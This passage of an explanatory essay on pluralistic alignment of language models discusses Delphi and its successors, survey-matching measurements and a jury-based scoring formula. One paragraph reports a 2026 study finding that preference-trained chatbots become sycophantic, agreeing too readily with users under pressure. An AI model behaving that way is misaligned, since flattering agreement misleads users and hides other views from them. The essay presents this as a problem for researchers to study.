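Distributional pluralism best fits the builders' comparison with a survey, but it is a poor way to advise individuals. If 60 people call an act wrong and 40 call it acceptable, a distributional model would tell about 60 of every 100 users that it's wrong and the others that it's acceptable. Each user would receive one verdict without knowing that chance had decided which. A researcher studying public opinion can collect many answers, but someone asking for help usually reads one. The model would also repeat a common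 prejudice as often as people hold it.

Sorensen and colleagues found signs that the training companies use to make chatbots helpful and harmless works against this third kind. They compared models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, before and after the models had this training. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. For Google's Gemma, it rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance increased in nearly all the comparisons, though the models are now old. A chatbot trained on human preferences may therefore have better moral defaults than a model without that training and still be worse at reflecting how people disagree.

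### Recent work and tests

Many researchers now use these three categories. The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports that developers often use steering to adapt models to particular cultures. It also mentions the view that ordinary chatbots are already somewhat Overton-pluralistic, because their longer answers tend to mention several perspectives.

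That range of views may not last through a conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that training on human preferences makes chatbots too ready to agree with the user, so an individual can lose sight of other views even if the model represents them well across the whole population. It reports measuring this gap in two leading models when prompts put them under pressure. Results from two models only illustrate the problem, but tests of single answers, like those of Kaleido, would not detect it.

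Tests of steering can also mislead if they check only final answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models followed an organization's own way of making decisions. In one area it studied, models were about equally accurate in their final answers even though they differed widely in how well they followed the process. A model asked to judge as a strict follower of Kant might similarly reach the right answer for the wrong reason, condemning a lie because of its bad consequences. It could then wrongly approve a lie that has good consequences.

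There is less evidence about matching the views of a population. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), many researchers have measured how far models are from public opinion, but few have tried to close the gap. Modular Pluralism, one system that did try, represents each community with a separate model and weights the models, for example by the proportion of Democrats or Republicans in the country. This works only if each model represents its community accurately, which is difficult to check. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) has a different goal and uses a simpler design, training one small model to produce a range of views by itself.

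### Whether the new outputs were a concession

Neither the ClarifyDelphi paper nor *Value Kaleidoscope* calls Delphi's single verdicts a mistake. ClarifyDelphi displays those verdicts and was trained using them, and Kaleido's creators used Delphi as the baseline when they turned lists of values into judgments. Asking for context and returning several values also fit the 2022 paper, in which Jiang and colleagues stressed context and listed the distribution of moral opinions as future work.

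*Value Kaleidoscope* complains that current AI systems "wash out variation" by combining opinions through majority votes, and it cites Talat and colleagues. The complaint applies to how Delphi's builders tested their model, though the paper does not mention this. The builders had seen the critics' first response eight months before they published their 2022 plans, so the plans may have been partly an answer to it.

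The researchers who built the new models accepted part of the criticism in practice, that a short verdict on a short description leaves out too much. They did not accept that researchers should stop building models of moral judgment, and the 2025 journal article still defended Delphi.

### Who makes the remaining choices

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the *Roadmap* does not settle whose values a model should follow, but they offer a way to make some of the choices explicit. Developers could assemble a jury of people, estimate how much each juror would like a given answer, and combine the scores with a formula that has an adjustable number, α. At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α increases, the scores of the least satisfied jurors count more, until only the lowest score counts.

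Suppose three jurors score two possible answers out of 10:

| Answer | Scores | α = 0 (average) | α = 1 (geometric mean) | α = ∞ (lowest score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 1 |
| B | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

The average favors answer A, which two jurors love and one hates. The other two settings favor B, which nobody loves or hates. The jurors' opinions are the same in each column, so the data cannot determine which answer is better. Someone has to decide how to weigh a majority's satisfaction against one person's strong objection, and that is a moral question. The formula also assumes that one juror's 9 means the same as another's.

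*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers state whose judgments they are trying to match, whether those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. Outsiders could then check the claim, but the developer would still choose whose judgments to match. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that companies are unlikely to preserve disagreement without an institutional commitment, because a product is easier to sell and maintain if it behaves the same way for everyone. Delphi's builders had wanted society to decide which moral standards machines follow. Their later models give society more options but don't provide a procedure for choosing among them.
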